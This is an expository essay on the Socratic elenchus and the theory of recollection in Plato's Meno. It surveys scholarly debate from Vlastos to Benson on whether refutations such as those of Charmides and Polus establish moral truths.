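# Socratic questioning, recollection and the recognition of moral truth

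## What are the Socratic elenchus and the theory of recollection?

The Socratic elenchus is the practice of refuting someone by drawing a contradiction from their own answers. The theory of recollection holds that what people call learning is the recovery of something the soul learned before its present life. Both come from the dialogues of the Athenian philosopher Plato (died 347 BCE), which are mostly philosophical conversations, usually with Socrates as the main speaker. Both ideas appear in the *Meno*, where Socrates refutes a young visitor's opinions about virtue, the visitor objects that nobody can search for what they do not know, and Socrates replies with the theory of recollection.

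### Socrates and Plato's dialogues

Socrates lived in Athens from 469 to 399 BCE and wrote nothing. He spent his time in the marketplace and other public places, questioning anyone who would talk to him about courage, piety and how to live. He took no money for it and denied that he was a teacher. When he was about seventy an Athenian jury condemned him to death for irreverence towards the gods and for corrupting the young.

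Accounts of Socrates from his own century and just after it disagree. The playwright Aristophanes, in a comedy of 423 BCE, made him the head of a school where young men learn slick arguments and ways to avoid paying their debts. The soldier and historian Xenophon made him a practical adviser with views on moneymaking and estate management. Plato, who was in his twenties when Socrates died, wrote of a man who claimed not to know the answers to his own questions and showed that other people did not know them either. Philosophers have usually preferred Plato's version, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* entry warns that Plato may have shaped the character for his own purposes. The encyclopedia's *Plato* entry goes further and treats the detailed arguments as more likely Plato's inventions than records of real conversations. From here on, "Socrates" therefore means the character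 in Plato's dialogues, and "the historical Socrates" means the man himself.

Plato gives Socrates a reason for questioning people. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of the defence speech at the trial, Socrates tells the jury that a friend once asked the oracle at Delphi about him and was told that no one was wiser. This puzzled Socrates, who was not aware of being wise about anything. He went to politicians, poets and craftsmen, hoping to find a wiser man and so refute the oracle, but each man thought he knew things he did not know. Socrates concluded that the wisest person is the one who understands how little his wisdom is worth, and that the god wanted him to go on testing people. He does not present himself as already knowing the answers to his questions. Benson, in *Socratic Method* (2009), finds that Socrates aims to persuade people of their ignorance if they turn out not to be wise,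 and to learn from them if they are.

The dialogues usually grouped as "early" or "Socratic" include the *Apology*, *Charmides*, *Crito*, *Euthyphro*, *Gorgias*, *Laches* and *Protagoras*. The "middle" group includes the *Phaedo*, *Symposium* and *Republic*. *When the Middle Comes Early* (Byrd, 2013) contrasts the Socrates of the early works, who professes ignorance and refutes others, with the Socrates of the middle works, who argues for positions. These positions include the immortality of the soul and the existence of "forms", such as justice itself, which are distinct from the many things people call just. Gregory Vlastos (1907–1991), the most influential modern interpreter of Socrates in the English-speaking world, held that the early dialogues preserve the philosophy of the historical Socrates and that the later ones contain Plato's own. In this scheme, the *Meno* is "transitional"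 because it begins like an early dialogue and then introduces mathematics and the idea that the soul existed before birth.

The scheme is contested, and the evidence for it is thin. Scholars can most securely set apart by style a late group of six works (*Laws*, *Sophist*, *Statesman*, *Timaeus*, *Critias* and *Philebus*), none of which matters much here. Alieva, in *Stylometry Against Stylometry* (2025), notes that most of the dialogues have no reliable date. According to a complaint in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* (1992), the standard order is circular in practice, since scholars use their views of Socrates and Plato to establish it. John Cooper, who edited a complete English Plato in 1997, objected that sorting the works into early and middle gives readers an interpretation before they have read anything.

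The *Meno* is a good test of the dispute. In *The Meno*, Ebrey argues that nothing outside the philosophical content of the dialogue shows that Plato wrote it after the Socratic works or before the middle ones. He explains its unusual topics by Meno's character. Meno is easily impressed by esoteric learning, so Socrates uses priests and geometry to draw him in. This argument seems enough reason not to rely heavily on the label "transitional". That matters for Vlastos, who came to suggest that Plato lost faith in the elenchus and then used recollection to justify it again, because his suggestion depends on the order of composition. "Early" and "middle" remain useful names for two sorts of dialogue, whatever their dates.

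Scholars cite Plato by the pages of an edition that Henri Estienne (in Latin, Stephanus) printed in 1578. Each page has sections lettered a to e, and modern editions and translations usually print the page numbers and letters in the margin. *Meno* 80d is section d of page 80, where Meno raises his objection about searching. The dialogue runs from 70a to 100c.

### How the questioning goes

"Elenchus" is the Latin form of a Greek word that often means refutation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* entry, the interlocutor (the person Socrates questions) must answer every question according to his own beliefs, and he, not any audience, judges the outcome. The interlocutor begins with a claim, usually one that implies he knows something about virtue. Socrates then gets him to agree to further statements and shows that they conflict with the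 claim.

Plato's *Meno* contains a short example of the elenchus. Meno has agreed that all good people are good in the same way, and he now proposes that virtue is the power of governing people. Socrates asks whether a child can govern his father, or a slave his master, and Meno thinks not. Socrates then asks whether they should add "justly and not unjustly" to the definition, and Meno says yes, because justice is virtue. The definition excludes children and slaves, though Meno has accepted that they can be virtuous, and without the addition it includes unjust rulers. Scholars disagree about whether such an argument can show that a claim is false or only that the interlocutor's beliefs are inconsistent.

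Many of these conversations start from the question "What is X?". In the *Laches* X is courage, in the *Euphyphro* piety, in the *Charmides* temperance. Socrates is not satisfied with examples. When Meno lists one virtue for a man, another for a woman and others for children and the old, Socrates complains that he asked for one virtue and received a swarm, and asks what all the bees in the swarm have in common. A good answer has to identify a feature that belongs to every case of X and to nothing else, and it has to explain what makes those cases X. In the *Euthyphro* Socrates considers whether the pious is what all the gods love. Even if the gods loved every pious act, that would not explain what makes the act pious, much as pleasing geometers does not explain what makes a figure a triangle.

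Socrates never clearly gets an answer that satisfies him, though scholars argue over one or two possible exceptions. The search usually ends in aporia, a state of perplexity. When Meno accuses him of perplexing people, Socrates replies that he does so only because he is more perplexed than anyone.

In Plato's dialogues, the people Socrates refutes seldom admit their ignorance. Benson counted 34 interlocutors in the Socratic dialogues, which for him include part of the *Meno*. Socrates examines the claims to wisdom of 21 of them. None proves to be wise, and only seven come to accept that they are ignorant. Others patch up their answer or offer a new one. Laches, a general, insists that he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words, and Euthyphro says he has to be somewhere else. Plato wrote everyone's lines, so these figures describe his picture of the method, not how real Athenians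 reacted. It is still striking that an admirer of Socrates portrayed the method this way. Two of the seven are Meno and one of his slaves, and by Benson's count they are the only ones with whom Socrates continues the conversation after they admit their ignorance.

### Virtue and the course of the *Meno*

Translators usually render the Greek word *aretē* as "virtue", though "excellence" would do nearly as well. A fast horse had *aretē*, and so did a sharp knife. In a human being, it was whatever made someone admirable and successful, and people disagreed about what that was. Socrates tells an Athenian politician that Meno wants the *aretē* by which people manage a household or a city well, look after their parents and know how to receive guests. Meno's own examples range from justice to political office and the possession of gold. Socrates keeps steering the discussion towards courage, piety,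 wisdom, temperance and justice, and thinks of virtue as something like the health of the soul. So when Meno asks where virtue comes from, he is asking how anyone becomes a good or a great human being, which is a wider question than a modern reader may expect. At the time, professional teachers known as sophists were charging fees for an answer.

Plato probably wrote the *Meno* about 385 BCE and set it early in 402, when Athens had just lost a long war with Sparta and endured a brutal oligarchy. Meno is an aristocrat of about twenty from Thessaly, in northern Greece, and an admirer of Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking. Contemporary readers would have known that he left soon afterwards to command mercenaries in Persia and died there. Xenophon remembered him as greedy and treacherous.

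The Meno opens with Meno asking Socrates whether virtue comes by teaching, by practice, by nature or in some other way. Socrates says he cannot tell, because he does not know what virtue is. Meno first lists the virtues of different people, then defines virtue as the power to govern, and then as the desire for fine things together with the power to get them. The last definition fails because Meno concedes that the things must be acquired justly, and since justice is a part of virtue, he has explained virtue by a part of itself. He compares Socrates to the torpedo fish, which numbs whoever touches it, because he believes he has made many good speeches about virtue and now cannot say what it is. He asks how Socrates will look for something when he does not know at all what it is, and how he would recognize it if he found it. Socrates answers that the soul is immortal and has already learned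 everything, so it can recollect what it once knew. To illustrate this, he questions one of Meno's slaves, who has had no lessons in geometry, until the slave works out how to construct a square with twice the area of a given one. Socrates then invites Meno to resume the search for what virtue is, but Meno would rather have his first question answered. Socrates argues that virtue must be a kind of knowledge and therefore teachable, and then that nobody seems to teach it, so perhaps it is not knowledge after all. Anytus, a politician who will later help to prosecute Socrates, joins them and leaves angry at the suggestion that the great men of Athens could not make their own sons good. Socrates concludes provisionally that virtuous people act on true belief, which comes to them as a divine gift, but he warns that nobody will know how people acquire virtue until they find out what it is.

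Socrates questions both Meno and the slave, but only the slave ends with a correct answer.

### What a "yes" can mean

Both of them often say "yes", and the reply looks the same on the page whether the speaker has been refuted, has gone along, or has seen that something is true and why. A person is refuted when his earlier answers force him to agree and he sees that he cannot keep everything he has said. A person may go along because the question suggested its own answer, because he respects the questioner, or because he is tired and wants the questions to end. These cases can overlap, since someone who merely goes along may still end up with a true opinion, and someone being refuted may see clearly that his claim was wrong.

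Meno shows how hard it is to tell whether someone believes what he agrees to under questioning. Ebrey points out that each of Meno's definitions leaves room for injustice, and that Meno agrees this is a fault each time Socrates raises it but repeats it in a new form in his next definition. Ebrey concludes that Meno does not truly believe what he has agreed to. He may be right, although a confused man who did believe it might make the same mistake. Socrates claims the opposite result with the slave, saying that he has only asked questions and that the opinions are the slave's own, but readers have doubted this ever since. Judging whether questioning can bring anyone to see a moral truth depends on telling these cases apart.

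Talk of moral truth assumes that there is something to be right about, and Socrates shared that assumption. He often begins by getting an interlocutor to agree that justice, or piety, is *something*. Meno resists a little. He grants that health and strength are the same in a man and a woman but feels that virtue is different. Socrates argues him out of this using his admission that nobody runs a city or a household well without justice and temperance. Even so, Meno doubts only that virtue is the same for everyone, not that people have virtues or that he could be mistaken about them. Nothing in the *Meno* is written to persuade a reader who thinks that no moral claim is true. Such a reader can accept that questioning exposes confusion or wins agreement, but not that it helps anyone see a moral truth.

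## What does a Socratic refutation prove?

Gregory Vlastos set the terms of the modern debate in a 1983 paper, "The Socratic Elenchus". He took the elenchus to be a search for moral truth in which Socrates argues against a claim that the other person really holds. Wolfsdorf, who surveys the debate in *Socratic Philosophizing*, lays out Vlastos's account in five steps:

1. The interlocutor asserts a thesis, *p*, which Socrates thinks is false.
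2. Socrates gets the interlocutor to agree to some premises, such as *q* and *r*.
3. Socrates argues from these premises. He does not argue for them.
4. He shows that the premises entail not-*p*, and the interlocutor agrees.
5. Socrates claims to have proved that *p* is false.

Scholars call the requirement of sincere answers the "say what you believe" rule. Brown, in *Socratic Methods*, finds Socrates insisting on it in the *Crito*, *Protagoras*, *Gorgias* and *Republic*. When the sophist Protagoras offers to grant a point "if you wish", Socrates refuses, because he wants to test the two of them, not an "if". Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, finds the rule surprising, since whether statements conflict doesn't depend on anyone believing them. Vlastos explained the rule by saying that Socrates has two aims in the elenchus: to find out how people ought to live, and to find out whether the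 person in front of him is living that way. Answers given for the sake of argument might help with the first aim but would be useless for the second.

### An example: temperance as quietness

The *Charmides* contains a short refutation (159b–160d). Socrates asks Charmides, a well-born youth with a reputation for temperance, what temperance is. The Greek word, *sōphrosynē*, literally means soundness of mind, and Athenians associated it with calm and decorous behaviour. Charmides hesitates, then says that temperance is doing everything in an orderly and quiet way, such as walking in the street and talking. He sums this up as a sort of quietness.

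Socrates first gets him to agree that temperance is a fine thing. He then goes through the activities of a schoolboy. Is it finer to write one's letters quickly or quietly? What about reading, playing the lyre, wrestling and running? Charmides prefers quickness every time, and he says the same about learning and remembering. Socrates concludes that temperance cannot be quietness, and Charmides accepts this. In outline:

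- *p*: Temperance is quietness.
- *q*: Temperance is always fine.
- *r*: Quietness is not always fine.

If *q* and *r* are both true, temperance has a feature that quietness lacks, so they cannot be the same thing and *p* is false. Likewise, any two of the three statements are consistent with each other and together entail that the third is false. So Charmides has learned that he cannot be right about all three, but the logic does not establish that *p* is the mistake.

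If Charmides had dropped *q*, he would have had to say that temperance is quietness, that quietness is sometimes bad, and that temperance is therefore sometimes bad. A boy too restrained to shout a warning would be temperate and also at fault. This is an odd view of a virtue, but people do say that someone is modest to a fault. Charmides could also have declined to commit himself. Tsouna (2022), in *Charmides’ First Definition of Sôphrosynê*, considers the objection that he should have said he could not know whether temperance is fine until he knew what it was. She answers that he is very young and has never talked with Socrates before, so he is in no position to raise such a point. Her answer explains why Plato did not give him the reply, but it does not show that the reply is wrong.

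Dropping *r* looks more promising. The Greek word for "quietly" can mean anything from calm and dignified to slow and sluggish, and Socrates' examples depend on this range. The opposite of playing the lyre quickly is playing it slowly, but a wrestler can be both quick and perfectly calm. Charmides said "a sort of quietness", so he could have explained that he meant composure, and that composure is always fine even if slowness is not. Some critics call Socrates' argument invalid. Tsouna thinks it is better than its reputation, because Socrates needs to show only that quietness is very often no finer than its opposite. Her defence works if the examples involve the kind of quietness Charmides had in mind, but, as she acknowledges, he never says which kind that is.

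Vlastos called the general difficulty "the problem of the elenchus". How can Socrates claim to have proved a thesis false when he has shown only that it conflicts with premises he has given no reason to accept? The difficulty matters to anyone who hopes to learn from being refuted. Davidson observes that nearly everyone has some false beliefs without knowing which they are, so people who make their beliefs consistent may as easily lose true beliefs as gain them. Charmides, for example, could have kept his definition of temperance as quietness by deciding that temperance is sometimes bad. If temperance is in fact always fine and is not quietness, his beliefs would then have been consistent, but he would have held two false beliefs instead of one.

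Plato seems to have been aware of the gap. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, points to a passage in the *Protagoras* (333a) where Socrates shows that two of Protagoras's statements clash and then asks which they should give up. In the *Charmides*, Socrates says that, so far as this argument goes, temperance is not quietness, and he reminds Charmides that they had assumed temperance to be fine. Vlastos's chief evidence for the fifth step comes from the *Gorgias*, where Socrates asks whether he has not proved that what he said was true (479e). So the boldest version of the claim rests mainly on one dialogue. Even so, Socrates regularly treats the thesis as the statement to give up, as he does in the *Protagoras* immediately after asking his question.

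### Vlastos's solution

Vlastos thought that Socrates relied on two assumptions that he never argued for:

- (A) Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- (B) Socrates' moral beliefs are consistent with one another.

From these Vlastos drew a conclusion:

- (C) Socrates' moral beliefs are all true.

If Socrates had a false moral belief, then by (A) he would also have true beliefs that contradict it, and his beliefs would be inconsistent. But by (B) they are consistent, so he has no false moral beliefs. In the argument with Charmides, Socrates accepts the premises that temperance is always fine and that quietness is not. If all his moral beliefs are true, those premises are true, and Charmides' thesis is false.

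(A) would also help Socrates if Charmides gave up *r* to save his definition. Charmides would still have other true beliefs that count against the definition, and Socrates could start again from those.

Vlastos held that Socrates believed (A) and (B) because, in his experience, people who denied his views kept contradicting themselves, while his own views survived one conversation after another. The textual evidence comes from the *Gorgias*, where Socrates tells Callicles, his most hostile opponent in the dialogue, to refute the claim that doing wrong and escaping punishment is the worst of evils. Otherwise, he says, Callicles will be at odds with himself for the rest of his life (482a).

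If this worked, Socrates would have a test for moral truth even though he says he is ignorant. According to Wolfsdorf (2019) in *Socrates, Vlastos, and Analytic Philosophy*, most scholars who study these dialogues in Vlastos's analytic style do not think it works.

### Objections to the solution

Richard Kraut, a former student of Vlastos, replied in the same volume that there was no problem to solve. Every argument starts from premises it does not argue for. If a proof had to justify all its premises, nobody would ever have proved anything. Socrates thinks his premises are true, and many are plausible on their face, such as the premise that doing well and doing badly are opposites. He is willing to reconsider a premise if someone gives him a reason to, and until then he is entitled to use it.

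Kraut is right about proof in general, but whether his reply works for a given refutation depends on whether its premises are more believable than the thesis. In the *Charmides*, *q* is probably more believable, but *r* is much less clearly so once Charmides distinguishes composure from slowness. We therefore have to test Kraut's defence against each refutation separately, and it will succeed for some and fail for others.

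Kraut also attacked the assumptions themselves. Socrates has a limited stock of arguments, so he could hardly believe that he would have a new one ready every time someone changed the premises. His confidence about Callicles needs only the weaker belief that people find certain moral convictions very hard to give up. And to know that people's *true* beliefs always contradict their false ones, Socrates would already have to know which moral beliefs are true, so he could not be using (A) to find out. Kraut rejected (B) because he took Socrates' professions of perplexity to be sincere, and someone who is sincerely perplexed about virtue does not have fully consistent views about it.

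In his answer, Vlastos conceded that no Socratic dialogue outside the *Gorgias* contains evidence for (A). He now said that in the dialogues he considered earlier, Socrates argues much as other philosophers do. He chooses premises that seem so reasonable, and that his interlocutors hold so firmly, that he sees little danger of anyone abandoning them to save a thesis. Vlastos later called (A) "Plato's gift to Socrates in the *Gorgias*", a phrase quoted in Bryn Mawr Classical Review's *Vlastos, Socratic Studies* (1994). The reviewer objects that the concession leaves it unclear why Socrates believed his stranger doctrines, because a commitment to consistency does not by itself produce any interesting moral claims.

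This complaint seems fair. After the concession, the fifth step rests in most dialogues on a fact about the interlocutor, that he would rather give up his thesis than his premises. He may hold on to a premise because it is obviously true, or because his friends would laugh at him for denying it.

Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith argued in 1984 that the solution fails even for the *Gorgias*. Their first objection, which Kraut had also made, is that Socrates could not have learned from any number of past refutations that people with false moral beliefs always have *true* beliefs that contradict them. An elenchus can reveal that someone's beliefs conflict, but not which of them are true. At most, Socrates could have learned that people who disagreed with him tended to contradict themselves.

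Their second objection is that (C) does not follow from (A) and (B). According to (A), a person with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it, but these need not all be moral beliefs. Suppose Socrates believed, falsely, that one ought to give wine to people with a fever. He also believed, truly, that one ought never to give sick people anything harmful, and that wine is harmful to people with a fever. These beliefs conflict, as (A) requires. But the belief that wine is harmful is a medical one, and his two moral beliefs are consistent with each other. So (B) is satisfied too, even though one of his moral beliefs is false.

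Brickhouse and Smith considered several repairs. (C) would follow if the contradicting beliefs in (A) were always moral ones, but Socrates sometimes needs non-moral premises to refute people, which counts against that version. (C) would also follow if (B) covered everything Socrates believes, but nothing suggests that he examined his opinions about medicine as rigorously as his opinions about justice. A more modest (B) would cover his moral beliefs and whatever non-moral beliefs he uses in refutations. Brickhouse and Smith found no evidence for this either. The *Gorgias* passage suggests that Socrates always says the same things, and a person can say the same inconsistent things for years. Ronald Polansky, who criticised Vlastos on other grounds, thought that experience might support the modest version, since these premises had been consistent with one another in many conversations. Wolfsdorf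 also allows that experience gives (B) some support, because the elenchus is a way of finding inconsistency and had revealed none in Socrates' moral beliefs. But (B) is of little use without (A), and the case for (A) is much weaker.

Potter raises a further difficulty for (A). Suppose someone has a false belief and just one true belief that conflicts with it, and he gives up the true one. He is now consistent and wrong, which cannot happen if (A) is true. So (A) requires everyone to have some true moral beliefs that they cannot get rid of, and the *Gorgias* does not explain where these would come from. The theory of recollection in the *Meno* might supply them.

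### Reputable premises

In 1985 Polansky proposed that Socrates argues from *endoxa*, reputable opinions held by most people or by the wise. Xenophon gives this some support, writing that Socrates argued from the most generally accepted opinions. Vlastos had rejected the idea, partly because he did not see how ordinary premises could lead to conclusions that shock people, as Socrates' do. Polansky answered that they often do lead to such conclusions. Vlastos had also pointed out that Socrates never describes his premises as widely accepted. Polansky replied that doing so would be a mistake, because Socrates wants his interlocutor's own opinion and does not want to press him with everyone else's.

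In the *Charmides*, for example, after quietness fails as a definition of temperance, Charmides suggests modesty. Socrates refutes this with Homer's line that modesty is no good to a man in need. Charmides immediately accepts the line, and Homer was about as reputable a source as an Athenian could name.

However, a reputable opinion can still be false, and sometimes the thesis is reputable too. When Charmides first defines temperance as quietness, Socrates remarks that people do say that quiet men are temperate. If general acceptance counts in favour of a premise, it also counts in favour of that thesis. Polansky's proposal explains why interlocutors agree to the premises so readily, but it does much less to explain why they should reject the thesis rather than a premise.

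Santana, who wrote the dissertation *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003), later argued that the premises carry more weight than the thesis because Socrates and the interlocutor both accept them, while only the interlocutor accepts the thesis. Their agreement adds little weight when Socrates proposed the premises and the interlocutor is a shy boy.

Michael Forster has argued that Socrates shows some theses to be self-contradictory. Such a refutation would be decisive, since it would have no extra premise to reject. This does not help with Charmides, because identifying temperance with quietness is not contradictory until someone adds that temperance is always fine and quietness is not. But Forster's argument suggests that Socrates' refutations may not all prove the same sort of thing. O'Connor's *Does Socrates Have a Method*, a review of essays by later scholars, reports a similar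 doubt about Vlastos's whole approach. Several of the essays find Socrates' arguments too varied to rest on any single set of assumptions.

### Benson's non-constructive reading

In 1987 Hugh Benson defended a non-constructive reading of the elenchus, on which it establishes only that the thesis and the premises cannot all be true. On what he calls the constructive reading, it can also establish that the thesis is false. He argued that two constraints on the elenchus make Vlastos's problem insoluble.

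The first constraint is a strict form of the "say what you believe" rule, which requires the interlocutor to believe the thesis and every premise. The second is that the interlocutor must be able to follow the argument and see that it is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Benson bases the second constraint on Socrates' aim of persuading people of their ignorance, since an argument they could not follow would not persuade them.

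Suppose Socrates tries to persuade Charmides that temperance is not quietness. By the first constraint, Charmides believes that temperance *is* quietness, and by the second, he has to accept that it is not, as the conclusion of a sound argument. He therefore believes both the thesis and its denial. According to Benson, the argument can persuade him only that he contradicts himself.

This conclusion does not follow from the two constraints. They require Charmides to believe his thesis when he states it, but not to go on believing it. A woman may believe that a shop is open and that it closes on Sundays, and then remember that today is Sunday. She decides that it is closed, rather than keeping contradictory beliefs, because she is surer of the day and the opening hours than she was of her first belief. Charmides could abandon his thesis in the same way. Whether he would be right to do so depends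 on whether he has better reason to believe the premises than the thesis.

In his later paper, Benson argues that Socrates recognizes no such difference. Socrates requires only that the interlocutor believe a premise, and he requires the same of the thesis. The premises and the thesis are therefore equally credible to him, so he cannot take the argument to show that the thesis is the false one. Benson cites a passage from the *Laches* in which Socrates asks whether a man who dives into a well without knowing how is braver than an expert diver, and allows the answer as a premise because Laches believes it. Benson also points out that, since Socrates will question anyone, the interlocutor's belief may be the only qualification that premises could have in all his conversations.

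A passage in the *Republic* seems to count against Benson's rule about premises. Thrasymachus, who holds that injustice pays, claims that injustice is a virtue, and asks what difference it makes to Socrates whether he believes this. Socrates says it makes none. Benson replies that the claim is the target of the argument that follows, not one of its premises. Socrates wants to use the opposite claim, that justice is a virtue, in a later argument, and he first derives it from other things Thrasymachus admits he believes. Benson therefore refines his rule so that the interlocutor must recognize that he believes a premise before Socrates can use it. He needs the same refinement for the argument with Polus, where Socrates attributes to Polus a belief that Polus denies having. But the reply creates a difficulty for Benson, because he also says that the interlocutor must believe the thesis, and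 here Socrates appears not to mind whether Thrasymachus does. Perhaps the real thesis is that injustice pays, which Thrasymachus certainly believes.

A larger weakness in Benson's argument is that the premises may have more to recommend them than Socrates requires, even if he requires only belief. A court may require every witness to take the same oath without supposing that all witnesses are equally reliable. Benson partly anticipates this objection. He says that Socrates can be said to mean to refute the thesis only if he notices that his premises are more credible and relies on that. This may be true of Socrates' intentions, but it does not limit what a refutation can establish. Someone who reads the *Charmides* and is more certain that temperance is always fine than that temperance is quietness has a reason to doubt the definition, whether or not Socrates saw the matter the same way,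 provided that the examples about quietness are also sound.

The non-constructive reading is strongest as an account of what Socrates can be sure of. Benson takes knowledge to require consistent beliefs, so if Charmides contradicts himself about temperance, Socrates can conclude that Charmides does not know what it is, even without deciding which of his beliefs is false. This reading also gives a good explanation of the rule that puzzled Davidson. If Charmides had agreed to the premises only for the sake of argument, the contradiction would have shown nothing about what he knows.

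Benson admits that his reading has a difficulty of its own. Socrates is supposed to be looking for knowledge of virtue, but he has long realized that he is unlikely to meet anyone who has it. It is therefore hard to see how he could hope to gain it by testing people who claim to have it.

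## Did Socrates' questioning ever yield positive moral knowledge?

Socrates' searches for definitions fail, so if he hoped to learn what virtue is, he had little success. The *Euthyphro*, *Charmides* and *Laches* end in aporia, as do the *Lysis*, on friendship, the *Hippias Major*, on the fine, and the first book of the *Republic*, on justice. Gentzler, in *Recollection and "The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus"*, observes that most of the early dialogues end this way, with the speakers bewildered.

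Yet he has firm moral convictions, and some of them shocked the people he talked to. In the *Crito* he is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito comes to help him escape. Socrates asks whether they still accept a principle they have often agreed on, that one must never do wrong (49a–e). If they do, they must not do wrong even in return for a wrong, so Socrates may not wrong Athens by escaping, however unjustly the jury treated him. Many Greeks thought a man ought to harm his enemies, and Socrates admits few people accept his view or ever will. In the *Gorgias* he goes further and says that doing wrong is worse for a person than suffering it.

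The *Crito* does not show how Socrates came by his principle, because he and Crito had agreed on it in conversations that Plato did not write. Ronald Polansky thought this was typical. According to *Socratic Philosophizing*, he argued that no single refutation establishes any of Socrates' central doctrines, such as that the soul matters more than the body. He also suggested that in the early dialogues Socrates is confirming his views to other people, not working them out for himself. If Polansky is right, the dialogues can show at most whether questioning supports those views. The best case that it does is in the *Gorgias*, where a refutation ends in a positive moral claim that Socrates says he has proved.

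### The refutation of Polus

Polus, a young teacher of public speaking and a follower of Gorgias, offers Archelaus as proof that wrongdoers can be happy. Archelaus became ruler of Macedonia by murdering his uncle, his cousin and his seven-year-old half-brother. Polus adds that Archelaus threw the boy down a well and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose. Socrates replies that such a man is wretched, and more wretched if he escapes punishment. He says that he, Polus and everyone else would rather suffer wrong than do it. Polus laughs and tells him to ask anyone in the room. Socrates says that he is not interested in how the others would vote and will call only one witness, Polus himself.

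The argument that follows (474c–475e) depends on a pair of Greek words. *Kalon* means beautiful, fine or admirable, and *aischron* means ugly or shameful. "Worse" also needs explaining. A note to one online excerpt from Plato's *Gorgias* points out that the word for "evil" here means harm to the agent. Polus already grants that injustice is morally bad, so Socrates has to show that it is bad *for* the unjust person. He argues as follows:

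1. Doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it.
2. Whatever is shameful is so because it is painful, or harmful, or both.
3. So doing wrong must be more painful than suffering it, or more harmful, or both.
4. Doing wrong is not more painful than suffering it.
5. So doing wrong is more harmful, and therefore worse.

Polus grants the first premise immediately, but he denies that what is more shameful is also worse. His position is sensible, since many people think cheating is shameful but benefits the cheater. Callicles, who later takes over the argument, thinks Polus granted the premise only out of shame. If Callicles is right, Polus did not say what he believed, and Socrates cannot count him as his one witness.

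Socrates supports the second premise with examples of fine things. People call a body fine, he says, because it is useful for something or because the sight of it gives pleasure. Polus agrees, and accepts the same about colours, shapes, sounds, laws and studies. He even congratulates Socrates on defining the fine by pleasure and good. Socrates then infers that the shameful must involve the opposites, pain and harm. For the fourth premise, he asks only whether people who do wrong feel more pain than the people they wrong, and Polus says they do not.

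The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning throughout. Polus accepts that neither he nor anyone else would choose what is worse, though he adds "by this argument at least". After a second argument, about punishment, Socrates concludes that a guilty man should hurry to the judge as a sick man hurries to the doctor. Polus calls this extraordinary (480e).

Vlastos argued in 1967 that the words do not keep the same meaning. Pakaluk (2005), in *Was Polus Refuted?*, a short discussion which shares its title with Vlastos's article, explains why. Anything painful is painful *to* someone. In the second premise, the pain has to be the observer's, since the person looking at a beautiful body is the one who feels the pleasure. In the fourth, Socrates compares the wrongdoer's pain with the victim's. If both premises are about observers, the fourth is doubtful, because someone who hears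 the story of the well may find the murderer more painful to think about than the boy. If both are about the people involved, the fourth is true but the second is not, or at least the survey no longer supports it.

A similar question arises about who is harmed. Socrates needs wrongdoing to harm the wrongdoer, but nothing Polus has agreed to implies that it does. Laws are on Socrates' list of fine things, and a good law benefits a whole city. Polus could therefore say that doing wrong is shameful because it harms the wrongdoer's city, and still prefer to be Archelaus. In a reply to Pakaluk, D. Levy asks how we know that we are not condemning an act merely because it is painful to watch or damages our own interests.

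In *But the Refutation Wasn't Refuted* (2005), Pakaluk defends the refutation with an idea from the *Euthyphro*, where the gods' love of pious acts does not explain what makes them pious. In the same way, he argues, the pain we feel when we judge an act shameful cannot be our reason for judging it shameful. If so, the second premise does not refer to the observer's pain, and both premises can be about the people involved. This is convincing for actions, since nobody thinks that murder is shameful because it pains bystanders. But it does not fit what Socrates says about bodies, where the pleasure of looking does seem to be the reason for calling them fine. If actions differ from bodies in this respect, a survey that starts with bodies and colours is weak evidence about actions, so Pakaluk's reply removes the ambiguity but leaves the second premise with little support.

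*Socratic Philosophizing* reports Michelle Carpenter and Polansky's more drastic suggestion that the argument is *deliberately* fallacious. On their reading, Socrates wrongs Polus by arguing unfairly, and so gives him an example of the injustice they are discussing. Irwin, in *The Strangeness of Socrates* (1991), a review of Vlastos's *Socrates, Ironist and Moral Philosopher*, credits Vlastos with decisively refuting the idea that Socrates sets out to deceive people. In any case, if the fallacy is deliberate, the argument gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion.

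*The Refutation of Polus in Plato's Gorgias Revisited* (2016) offers a better defence. It treats the argument as incomplete because one of its main premises needs more support, which Socrates supplies later, in his conversation with Callicles and in the myth that closes the dialogue. One passage that could help is 506d–507c, where Socrates argues that a soul is good when it has its proper order, that an orderly soul is temperate, just, pious and brave, and that a person with such a soul is happy. If injustice is a disorder of the soul, then wrongdoing harms the wrongdoer, which the argument with Polus failed to show. By this point, however, Callicles has largely stopped cooperating and Socrates is answering his own questions, so the support comes from his own theory of the soul, which no opponent has conceded.

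Pakaluk's second difficulty is that the argument shows, at most, that committing any given wrong, such as a theft or a murder, is worse than being the victim of that same wrong. It does not show that telling a small lie is worse than being murdered. Socrates sometimes needs only the weaker claim, as when he later tells Callicles that any wrong done to him is worse for the person who does it than for him (508e). But he has also told Polus that, if he had to choose between doing wrong and suffering it, he would choose to suffer it (469c). Someone who had to either tell a small lie or be murdered would need the stronger claim to justify choosing to be murdered.

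### "Iron and adamant"

Near the end of his argument with Callicles in Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates returns to his conclusion and says that reasons "of steel and adamant" hold it fast, or at least seem to (Lamb's 1925 translation). Scholars usually quote the phrase as "iron and adamant", adamant being a legendary unbreakable substance. Unless Callicles or someone bolder can undo these reasons, he adds, Callicles must accept what he says. Socrates then says that he does not know how the matter stands, but that nobody he has met has been able to deny his view without becoming ridiculous (508e–509a).

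In the *Apology*, Socrates says that he has no wisdom, great or small, and also that he *knows* it is bad and shameful to do wrong and to disobey a superior, god or man (29b). It is hard to see how he can consistently say both. Lesher, in *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge* (1987), counts nine places in the *Apology* where Socrates claims to know something or says that others do. Most concern everyday matters, such as that he is making himself disliked, but three are about what is bad.

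Norman Gulley thought that Socrates only pretended to be ignorant, to encourage other people to look for the truth. Terence Irwin thought that Socrates had given up any claim to knowledge and was content with true belief. Vlastos rejected both views in 1985. Pretending would break Socrates' own rule that people should say what they believe, and in the *Apology* he also professes ignorance in a speech, where he has no interlocutor to encourage. If he were content with true belief, his lifelong search for knowledge would be a charade, and he would not be entitled to say that he knows anything about right and wrong.

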